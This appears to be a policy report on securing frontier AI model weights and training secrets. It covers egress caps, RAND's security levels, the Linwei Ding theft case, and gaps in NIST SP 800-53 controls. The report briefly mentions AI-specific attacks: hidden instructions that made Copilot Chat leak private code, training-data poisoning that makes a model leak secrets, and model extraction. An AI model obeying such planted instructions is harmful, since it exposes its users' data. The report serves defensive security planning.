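| The same 70 billion, compressed fourfold | 35 GB | 35 seconds | 8.4 hours | 3.5 days |
| A GPT-3 adapter | 35 MB | 0.04 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |

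These times assume that the gateway also enforces the cap as a per-second rate, which for 100 gigabytes a day is about 1.2 megabytes per second. If the gateway only checked the day's total, an intruder could send the compressed model in 35 seconds and stay within the limit.

A cap on outgoing data protects weights better than it protects most secrets, because weights are much larger. A password or an encryption key fits in a few bytes, and a thief can send a valuable design document in less than a second at almost any speed. A thief can also use a tenth of a customer database, but a model usually can't run with only a tenth of its weights. A developer that stops a ten-day transfer on the third day has therefore probably prevented most of the harm.

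The developer can choose the cap by working backward from how long it needs to detect an intruder. If the file is *S* gigabytes, a thief can compress it by a factor of *k*, and detection and response take *D* days, the cap should be below

$$C = \frac{S}{k D}$$

A thief could shrink the one-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes by rounding its weights to four bits. To have 30 days to respond, the developer would then have to cap outgoing data below about 17 gigabytes a day.

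### Room for honest answers

The cap also has to leave room for customers' answers, which are small when they are text. A token of English averages about four bytes. Suppose a group of accelerators holding one copy of the trillion-weight model produces 10,000 tokens per second for all its customers. It would send out 40 kilobytes per second, or about 3.5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, it would take 289 days to send out as much data as the weights contain. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would allow almost three times the normal volume and make the theft take 100 days.

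In practice, the traffic is larger than the text because a server that streams its answer usually wraps each small piece in a message with labels and identifiers. If the wrapping brought every token to 200 bytes, the same group would send about 173 gigabytes a day and exceed a 100-gigabyte cap. The provider can avoid this by having a gateway count the text before adding the wrapping. Models that generate images or video need a much higher cap, which protects their weights less.

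Scale causes a more serious problem. A provider with 1,000 such groups sends about 3.5 terabytes of legitimate text a day, more than three times the size of the model. A single cap on the whole site can't be lower than that, so each group needs its own. But an intruder who controlled 100 groups could still take a different hundredth of the weights from each, and at 10 gigabytes per group would have the full terabyte in a day. The provider can make this harder by comparing the data that leaves each group with the number of tokens it billed to customers. An intruder would then have to replace genuine answers with pieces of the weights, and customers would complain about the missing answers.

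The device that enforces the cap on outgoing data must be separate from the inference server, because an intruder who has taken over the server can turn off any limit that runs on it.

### What Anthropic and RAND describe

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced egress bandwidth controls that it called preliminary. They limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes them among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others follow established practice, but the company considered these "more unique" and experimental.

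Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even after seriously compromising its other systems. It said that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving and why. In the longer run, it thought it might have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Its announcement listed egress controls among the measures it would continue to improve.

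Anthropic did not publish the size of the cap or the results of any attempt to get around it, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked. The security standard behind these measures also did not cover employees with access to the weights or states that specifically target the company. These attackers are among the most likely to get past a server's other defenses, and a cap may be most valuable against them.

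Cloud companies that run Anthropic's models also hold copies of the weights, and Anthropic required them to have equivalent security controls. Its summary lists controls including multi-factor authentication, audit logging and penetration testing, but not a limit on outgoing data. The summary may be incomplete, but a missing limit would matter because a thief would naturally choose the copy that can be transferred out fastest.

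RAND's report on model weights recommends hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. To resist the most capable states, it also recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between networks that hold weights and the outside world. An intruder who takes over the gateway can raise a limit set in software, but not a physical one such as a slow link.

### The controls on outgoing data

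SP 800-53 has several controls on outgoing data, but none of them requires a cap based on the size of what it protects.

| Control | What the organization has to do | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4 | Enforce its own policy on where information may flow | Yes |
| SC-7(5) | Block connections that it has not approved | Yes |
| SI-4(4) | Monitor incoming and outgoing traffic for unusual activity | Yes |
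| SC-7(10) | Prevent exfiltration and test for it regularly | No |
| SC-31(2) | Reduce covert channels to a bandwidth that it sets | No |
| AU-5(3) | Reject or delay traffic that would overload its audit logs | No |

SC-7(10) has the right purpose, which is to "prevent the exfiltration of information", and it requires organizations to conduct exfiltration tests as often as they specify (myctrl.tools, *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*). The tests are an improvement on the previous revision, which did not require them (Tenable, *Prevent Unauthorized Exfiltration*). NIST leaves SC-7(10) out of all its baselines, but FedRAMP includes it in its own high baseline for cloud services (ATO Pathways, *SC-7.10*), so a company that hosts models for agencies at that level already has to apply it.

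Taken literally, SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration, which no connected system can guarantee, so an assessor has to judge whether the organization's techniques are reasonable. The control's discussion section suggests analyzing traffic for unexpected volumes, which would probably catch a terabyte leaving in 17 minutes but might miss a slow transfer. The control does not require a fixed limit on outgoing data, and the only value it leaves the organization to set is how often to run exfiltration tests. Vendors of compliance tools can interpret the control very loosely. One of the 18 automated checks in Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* is whether disk encryption is switched on, which does not slow an intruder who can read the decrypted weights.

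AC-4 could accommodate a cap on outgoing data, because the organization writes the flow policy that the control enforces. A developer could limit the data leaving a group of accelerators to 10 gigabytes a day, and an assessor would then have to check that limit. But flow policies normally restrict the kind of information and its destination, not the amount. A developer whose policy only prohibited weights from leaving could pass if its gateway blocked files that looked like weights. An intruder could disguise the weights to get past that gateway, but a cap would still apply to every byte, whatever it contained.

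Intruders can also hide data in traffic that appears to serve another purpose, which is the kind of covert channel that SC-31 addresses. According to *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, looking for these channels is useful for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks, which is close to a frontier developer's situation. SC-31(2) comes closest to a cap on outgoing data, since the organization sets a maximum bandwidth. However, that maximum applies only to covert channels, so it wouldn't limit a thief who sends the weights over an ordinary encrypted connection.

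AU-5(3) requires a limit on ordinary network traffic, but the limit is meant to keep audit logs from filling up. A developer with plenty of log storage could set it high enough for an attacker to extract the weights in minutes.

SC-7(10) is therefore an unselected control, while a cap on outgoing data based on the size of the weights is a missing control. The second classification is a close call, because an overlay could add SC-7(10) and write a limit into AC-4's policy. Without an overlay, one developer might choose a limit that delays a thief for a month and another might choose one that delays him for an hour, and both could comply with the same control text.

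A new enhancement to SC-7 could state the limit as a minimum time: "Limit data leaving [organization-defined components] so that copying out [organization-defined information] takes at least [organization-defined time period]." The developer would then have to lower its cap on outgoing data if it moved to a smaller or more compressed model. Testers could check the limit during the tests that SC-7(10) already requires. They would send random data from the inference server as fast as possible and calculate how long copying out the weights would take at that speed.

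Developers would still need exceptions to the cap, because they sometimes move weights on purpose. Sending a new one-terabyte model to 12 data centers means 12 terabytes of outgoing data in perhaps a few hours. Someone must be able to lift the cap, and a thief will try to obtain or forge that person's approval. Anthropic requires a second person to approve each employee's request for access to the weights, and a developer could apply the same rule to lifting the cap.

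A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk of weights out of the building. An intruder also may not need to move the weights. Someone who controls the inference server can run the model there with its safeguards switched off, and the answers contain no more data than an ordinary customer's.

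## Loss of training insights through people and documents

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights because weights are so large, but an insight about how to train a model can be short enough for someone to remember and repeat. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero roughly by letting the model write out its working and rewarding it only when the final answer was right. DeepSeek published this method, but developers keep many others secret, and employees can reveal them by copying documents, changing jobs or talking too freely.

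### What a thief gains from an insight

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition covers architectures, training recipes, data-cleaning and fine-tuning methods, and tricks that make a finished model run faster. It excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

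A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document, on a slide for executives and in its inventors' memories. A thief needs only one of these. Some insights, such as a training pipeline, take up tens of thousands of lines of code, but small insights can be just as valuable. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

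A stolen training insight can be used in every model the thief trains from then on, while stolen weights provide only one model, though it works immediately. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. A developer that had obtained RLHF before its publication could have made each of its later models much more useful, but it would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these resources can sell the insight to someone who has them.

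Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of how much insights have been worth overall. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a developer needs $C_0$ today, then after *t* months of such progress it needs

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/8}$$

As methods improve, the computing power needed to match a given model falls to 35 percent of the original amount after one year and 12.5 percent after two. A developer that acquired a rival's entire two-year lead in methods could therefore match the rival's models with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. A single stolen document would be worth far less, because the gains came from many separate improvements.

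### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Chip designs are a borderline case under RAND's definition, but a written training recipe could leave a company in the same way.

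Accounts differ on how much material the former Google engineer took. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit cites a 2025 indictment alleging over 1,000 and trial evidence on more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The 105 may be a count of secrets rather than pages, since Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that the defense disputed a charge of stealing over 100 trade secrets.

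According to the original indictment of March 2024, Ding avoided notice by a Google system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of the company's network. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. The PDFs presumably lacked the names and formats that would have linked them to the originals. He uploaded them to one of Google's own services, which its network had little reason to block. A cap on outgoing data would not have helped. At 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text take up 42 megabytes, which could leave in 36 seconds under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day.

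In December 2023, Google noticed a later upload that Ding had made while in China. He told the company's investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company, Zhisuan. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Mint reports that prosecutors also said an intern had used Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

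Ding evidently expected the know-how to be useful. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets because many employees and contractors could read them. They also argued that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law. In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

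Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing on September 1, Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property" and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentencing guidelines had suggested six months at most.

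The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ETV Bharat, *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up program MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

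### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Ding left a trail of files, but theft is harder to prove when people pass on secrets in conversation. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over eight engineers and executives who had left xAI for OpenAI that summer. xAI claimed that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material, and that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or at least benefited from it.

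Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint in February 2026 but let the company try again. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that xAI had to show what OpenAI itself did, not just what its new employees had done before they joined. Courts in some states accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California rejects the theory because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor.

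The second version of the case rested on xAI's claim that Li had revealed its reinforcement learning and other post-training methods for Grok 4 in a single presentation to OpenAI while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version on June 15, this time permanently. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports her view that xAI had failed to show either that Li disclosed trade secrets in the talk or that OpenAI had induced him to misappropriate any.

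According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, Lin also held that the claim would have failed even if Li had revealed the methods. A claim under federal trade secret law requires that the company acquired, disclosed or used a secret, and listening to a candidate who volunteers one is not enough to acquire it. A slide marked "confidential" did not prove that OpenAI's engineers knew they were seeing xAI's secrets, because the label could have referred to the recruitment talks.

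OpenAI calls the suit baseless and asked the court in July to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reports that xAI gave notice of an appeal the same day. xAI has also sued Li, who denies wrongdoing, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. If Lin's reading stands, a developer whose method comes out in a job interview may have a claim against the candidate, but it has one against the new employer only if it can show that the employer sought or used the secret.

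### How RAND scored the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to list every way an insight could get out. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by written questionnaire, and interviewed eight people in more depth. The result is a list of 44 attack vectors in nine categories. They took 38 from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and added six:

- former employees who share what they know
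- elicitation, which means drawing someone out in a seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Most of the additions would be nearly useless for stealing weights, because nobody can read a terabyte off a screen, though they could expose a diagram on a whiteboard. The report cites a 1980 court case in which US drug agents used a telescope to read labels inside an apartment from across the street.

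The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack vector was feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state that spends up to $1 billion on one operation. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. With a simple linear conversion, for example, 15 yes votes out of 20 would give a 4. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would be easy or usually succeed. The researchers also scored the defenses, and used the gap between the attack and defense scores to find where a draft security level was too weak or too strict.

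The experts considered several attacks feasible even for amateurs. Two of them, tricking employees into helping (social engineering) and learning secrets from former employees, depend directly on people. The others were using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tampering with open-source software that the developer uses. These mostly succeed because the defender makes a mistake. The experts rated compromising hardware before delivery as much less feasible for weak attackers, who lack access to factories.

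The workshop participants worried most about spying through people, which includes bribery, extortion, seduction, sending a trained agent to apply for a job, and elicitation. AI researchers are easy targets for elicitation because they like to discuss their work and may not know which details are secret. An attacker at a conference dinner could propose a slightly wrong theory and wait for someone to correct it.

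These scores are the opinions of a small group and are not based on counts of real incidents. Much of the group consisted of security engineers and security managers, and three participants specialized in spying through people. Only one member of the group had expertise in AI research. The group was well qualified to judge how secrets leak, but less qualified to judge how much a restriction would slow research.

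### Five levels of protection

The report defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop one class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the previous level and builds on the protection of the weights. A developer may choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds for insights |
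|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring software on important computers |
| ISL2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the information, security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices |
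| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Encryption between compartments, two-person access, soundproof rooms, travel rules |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, work only at approved sites, nobody in more than one top compartment |

Level 3 includes clipboard controls, which would have made Ding's copying into Apple Notes harder, and behavior monitoring, which could have flagged the uploads. Level 4 adds deliberate misinformation, or "canary traps". In one common version, each person gets a slightly different text, so a leaked copy identifies its source. For level 5, the researchers say only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

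Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that most frontier developers have already reached the first two levels or could do so without much trouble. Level 3 resembles the practices of defense contractors. The top two levels may require government help to vet staff and build secure sites, which can take years.

### Compartments and their cost

Compartmentalization divides secret work into parts and lets each person see only the parts they need. At level 2, this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds code names, lists of authorized people and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, the operating system enforces the boundaries, so even an administrator of one compartment cannot open files in another. A spy hired by the company would then have access to only one area of research.

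Compartments limit leaks by restricting who can discuss what, but the same restriction hinders research. Suppose a developer has 200 researchers, who form 19,900 possible pairs. Dividing them into ten compartments of 20 limits a leaker to about a tenth of the secrets, but leaves only 1,900 pairs free to discuss their work. The real loss is smaller, because most of the separated pairs would never have talked and a sensible developer would group people who work together. Still, researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, and level 5 forbids anyone to belong to two of the most secret compartments. Level 5 also restricts travel and may require living quarters on site.

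AI coding assistants create a new way for information to cross these boundaries. An assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which hidden instructions made GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from private projects. At level 4, they would ban assistants that run outside the developer's own machines.

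The experts agreed that developers need to compartmentalize information but disagreed about how far to go. Participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The experts also argued over measures that slow research down. Both sides accepted that strict security was expensive and that strong attackers might make it necessary, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption.

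Whether strong protection is worthwhile depends heavily on how long an insight would stay secret without it. A soundproof building makes little sense for a trick that competitors will discover within months. It makes more sense for a method that would give a lead of several years, if the developer can recognize such a method in time. RAND deliberately does not estimate the value of particular insights, so its security levels can help a developer decide how to protect a secret but not which secrets to protect.

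### The case for open methods

Keeping methods secret also deprives everyone else of them. RLHF, for example, makes models more useful and is also a standard way of teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. If its inventors had kept it to themselves, other developers might have released less safe models for years. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the field built on it, including companies that now compete with Google.

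Security researchers have also long opposed the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies their objection to AI. Attackers may discover the design anyway, and honest outsiders cannot find its flaws while it is hidden. By this reasoning, a developer that keeps its safety methods secret may learn that they don't work only after others do.

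The objection is strongest for safety methods. It is weaker for a cheaper training method, which a developer hides because competitors would use it, not because secrecy keeps the model safe. Publishing such a method also helps developers that ignore safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether spreading general improvements is good for society, but they are particularly concerned about fine-tuning and prompting techniques, because a small team can apply them cheaply to a public model. Under a reasonable policy, developers would publish safety methods by default and need a specific reason to keep one secret.

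### Controls on people and documents

SP 800-53 deals with people and documents fairly well.

| Loss | Nearest control | In the high baseline? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies documents to a private account | PM-12, insider threat program | No (organization-wide control) | Unselected control |
| A former employee still has a company laptop or login | PS-4, personnel termination | Yes | Covered |
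| A stranger draws a researcher out in conversation | AT-2(3), training on social engineering and mining | Yes | Covered, as far as training works |
| A visitor reads a screen | PE-5, access control for output devices | Yes | Covered |
| An AI assistant shows code to the wrong employee | AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Covered |
| A stolen document appears online | AU-13, monitoring for information disclosure | No | Unselected control |

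PM-12 is the closest match for the Ding case. It requires an insider threat program with an incident team from several disciplines, and NIST's discussion suggests combining technical records with information from human resources and other departments. Google had logs of Ding's uploads, badge records from when he was in China, and eventually news of his second job. Each was easy to overlook on its own. But PM-12 does not specify what the program must monitor, so a company could have a team in place and still miss a slow series of uploads.

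Federal agencies have to implement PM-12, which requires an insider threat program, even though it is outside the baselines. A private developer that applied only the high baseline to its research systems would not have to set one up.

Another unselected control, AC-3(3), would have addressed the copying itself. It requires mandatory access control, which stops even authorized readers from passing information to people or files not cleared for it. If this control had been set up properly, Ding's laptop should have blocked him from pasting a secret document into an ordinary note. AC-3(3) is also the best match for RAND's level 4 compartments, whose boundaries the operating system enforces.

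The PS family covers employees from hiring to departure. The high baseline requires screening (PS-3), signed access agreements (PS-6) and penalties for breaking the rules (PS-8). Screening is unlikely to expose a well-trained agent with a clean record. Ding passed whatever checks Google made in 2019, years before he started copying. PS-3 allows rescreening, but the organization decides when to do it.

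PS-4 requires an organization to disable a departing employee's access within a set time and take back its equipment. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to *File First, Pay Later*, Apple alleges that one of its former engineers kept a company laptop and used a flaw in the login system to download dozens of confidential files after he left. OpenAI has responded that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If the allegation is true, an assessor would have to fail Apple's system under PS-4.

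AT-2 requires security training for everyone who uses a system. The high baseline also requires lessons on the warning signs of an insider threat (AT-2(2)) and on social engineering and "social mining", which means collecting information about an organization from its people (AT-2(3)). These lessons cover elicitation in principle, but they will not help much unless the developer also tells its researchers which methods are secret, because a researcher discussing learning rates with a friendly professor can easily forget a general warning about strangers.

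AU-13 requires an organization to search public sources for signs that its information has leaked, and to notify the right people when it finds any. AU-13(3) extends the search to outsiders who are copying the information without permission. Google widened its investigation when it learned about Ding's appearance in Beijing, the kind of clue this control is meant to find. But the organization chooses which sites to search and how often, and even if it discovers a leak quickly, a competitor may already have read the document.

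AC-6 covers the AI assistant because its wording includes processes that act on a user's behalf. An assessor who got the assistant to display a file the user was not allowed to open would have to fail the system. It is less clear whether AC-6 applies if the developer trained the assistant on the secret code, because the assistant can then answer without opening a file. RAND's level 2 addresses this by controlling which insights go into training data, and a developer could write the same rule into its information flow policy under AC-4.

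None of these losses requires a new control. An overlay could add PM-12, AC-3(3) and AU-13, and have each developer name its secret methods in its training and access rules.

### Knowledge that no control can hold

An AI developer can disable a researcher's account on her last day, but she still remembers what she learned. PS-6 lets the developer hold her to a confidentiality agreement, and PS-4(1), which is in no baseline, has her sign a reminder of her obligations when she leaves. Neither stops her from approaching a problem differently because she knows what failed at her old company, and she may not realize that this knowledge is secret. Compartmentalizing information limits what she knows, but she still needs to know enough to do her job. California law protects her right to take a similar job with a competitor. The catalog's controls therefore cannot keep her from taking what she remembers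 to a new employer, though they can address any files she takes.

The same is true when another developer makes the discovery independently. The original developer loses its advantage even though nothing has left its systems. It also has no legal claim, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering as an improper way to acquire a trade secret.

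SP 800-53 partly addresses publication. AC-22, which every baseline includes, requires an organization to review material before posting it on its public systems, and PL-4(1) restricts what employees post elsewhere. These controls can stop a careless blog post. They do not apply when a developer approves a paper and later regrets it or when a rival publishes the same method first, and in both cases the method cannot be made secret again.

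A released product can also reveal how it was made. Outsiders can time a model's answers, compare its scores, or measure its width where the API allows it. Sometimes competitors only need to know that an approach works. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, when it released the model in September 2024, but anyone could see that it spent time thinking and solved harder problems. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. People dispute how much DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's outputs, but it did not need a stolen document to know that the idea was worth trying. OpenAI would have had to withhold the model to keep competitors from learning this.

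## Proposals to extend or replace the catalog

An overlay can address several of the losses described so far by adding an existing control that the high baseline leaves out. NIST has been working on overlays for AI since 2025, but its project page listed no drafts on October 20, 2026. In earlier proposals, MITRE, the nonprofit research organization behind the ATLAS catalog of attacks, matched existing controls to AI threats, and RAND drew up security levels based on attackers' capabilities.

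### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST announced its project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in a concept paper on August 14, 2025. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, describes it as an adaptation of existing federal standards to the weaknesses of AI. It has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a language model that summarizes documents
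- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

Only the last is written for companies that own frontier weights. The other four mostly concern organizations that use AI in their own work, often with a model that belongs to someone else.

NIST expects the controls for AI to largely resemble those for any other software, according to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev's (2025) slides for a public webinar. Their method has four steps: choose a use case, assess its risks, select and tailor controls for those risks, and compare the result with what the organization already does. Their list of 13 risks to generative AI includes data poisoning and prompt injection but not theft of the weights. That omission is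 understandable for an organization that rents its model, but a developer would have to make a new list.

NIST's COSAiS project is late. NIST first hoped to release a draft overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. As of October 20, the most visible change was the project's name. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of September 29 requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so COSAiS became COSIS. The project still covers the same five use cases, including one for ordinary predictive software.

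### The January 2026 outline

NIST (2026) has published one detailed part of the project, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Neither resembles a frontier model, but the outline shows how NIST intends to write the whole series of overlays.

The outline works through 11 controls as examples.

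| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the outline adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Separate identities for training pipelines and inference services |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Models, machine learning libraries and data pipelines in the record |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | A check on how each change affects the model's behavior |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scans at deployment and after major changes to the model |
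| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes | Alerts when a model's responses look abnormal |
| SA-11(2), threat modeling | No | Tracking of weaknesses in the model, data and tools |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Minimum results before a model goes into service |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat information | No | Lessons from earlier deployments |
| SC-5(3), denial-of-service monitoring | No | A watch for uncontrolled queries |
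| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Protection of the deployed model against leaks through use |
| SI-3(8), detection of unauthorized commands | No | Checks for system commands hidden in input |

Another 48 controls and enhancements are candidates for inclusion. They include SC-28 on stored information, SI-15 on output filtering, and SI-23 on splitting information into fragments and spreading them over several systems. The list omits dual authorization (AC-3(2)), data mining protection (AC-23) and hardware-enforced separation (SC-49), although each would help protect weights.

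NIST assumes that the organization has rated its AI system moderate-impact and already follows the moderate baseline. It asked reviewers about this assumption and plans to revisit it. The assumption may be right for a system that screens applicants, but it is wrong for frontier weights, because their theft could do severe harm. The developer overlay would start from the moderate baseline, which has 83 fewer controls and enhancements than the high baseline. NIST could add the ones that matter. The list of candidate controls already includes penetration testing (CA-8), which SP 800-53B selects only for high-impact systems.

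A less obvious weakness is that the outline puts most of its advice in the controls' discussion sections, which are not binding. It changes only the discussion for ten of the 11 controls and also fills in a blank for RA-5, but it doesn't change the requirement of any control. A developer could therefore ignore most of the new advice and pass. The overlay would still have some effect, because six of the 11 controls are outside the moderate baseline and an organization that adopts the overlay would have to implement them.

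NIST's template for the overlays allows changes to a control's wording, and in the outline NIST invites reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 doesn't have.

### Model extraction in the outline

The outline labels each control with codes from NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Three of the 11 controls, SC-5(3), SC-7(10) and SI-4(2), carry the code NISTAML.031, which appears to stand for model extraction. Model extraction means working out a model, or part of it, from its responses, as Carlini and colleagues did with the output layers of OpenAI models.

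SC-7(10) is the most relevant of these. NIST intends it to prevent the exfiltration of "the deployed model algorithms, data structures, and training data" through use of the application, which nearly describes extraction. But the tests NIST suggests are for attackers who plant inputs to obtain training data. A developer could pass those tests even if attackers could recover the model's last layer through its API.

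The outline also applies SC-7(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the grounds that exfiltration may do less damage during development and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it. This would be a bad rule for the developer overlay because a checkpoint from the last week of a frontier training run is worth nearly as much as the finished model, and a training cluster holds many of them.

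The other two controls help less. The advice under SC-5(3) is mostly about overload and corrupted data. SI-4(2) calls for alerts when a model's responses fall outside established limits, but distillation and the attack on the output layer both work with normal responses. The outline therefore mentions model extraction but requires nothing that would have stopped either attack.

### The overlay for AI developers

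NIST plans to publish the developer overlay as NISTIR 8605C, the fourth of five volumes. It hopes to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer volume would be a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to two other NIST documents:

- SP 800-218A, a guide to secure software development for makers of generative AI, which identifies the model artifacts most critical for security and good practices for securing them
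- draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gives developers practices for keeping powerful models from being misused

The overlay would take its goals from the two documents and its controls, which an assessor can check, from SP 800-53. If a practice tells developers to restrict access to a certain model artifact, the overlay could cite AC-3 and AC-6, name the artifact in the relevant blanks, and add AC-3(2) where two people should approve each export. Developers would no longer have to decide which of a thousand items apply to a weight file.

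The mapping can cover only what its source documents cover. AI Era's *NIST SP 800-218A*, an unofficial summary, explains that the guide covers the sourcing of data and the training, fine-tuning and evaluation of models but leaves out deployment and operation. Distillation, break-ins through an inference server and the attack on the output layer all happen during operation, so NIST would have to take its practices against them from AI 800-1 or write its own. A mapping also cannot add a control that the catalog lacks, such as a limit on outgoing data based on the size of the weights.

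NIST describes even the mapping as dependent on resources. A developer that wanted guidance on weights in 2026 had to look elsewhere.

### MITRE's map of threats

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, wrote for federal agencies and the assessors who inspect their systems. They were responding to the lack of NIST guidance on securing AI, four months before the concept paper appeared. Their main table lists 40 threats and divides an AI system into four elements:

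- the environment, meaning networks, computers and storage
- the platform, meaning the operating system and other software
- the models
- the data used for training and tuning

For each threat, the table gives the relevant SP 800-53 controls under each element, a description of the problem, the risk that remains after the controls are in place, and the matching ATLAS entry. An assessor planning an inspection can look up a threat, see which controls to examine, and take questions for the system's owner from an appendix. The framework selects 100 controls from the catalog and adds none of its own. It lists 15 of the 100 as belonging to no baseline.

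SAFE-AI covers model extraction under "model exposure", which includes both copying a trained model directly and learning enough about it to build an equivalent. It assigns 15 controls to this threat, including AC-3, AC-6, SC-4 and SC-28. All are in the high baseline except AC-24, on access control decisions, and SI-20, the tainting control that resembles a watermark.

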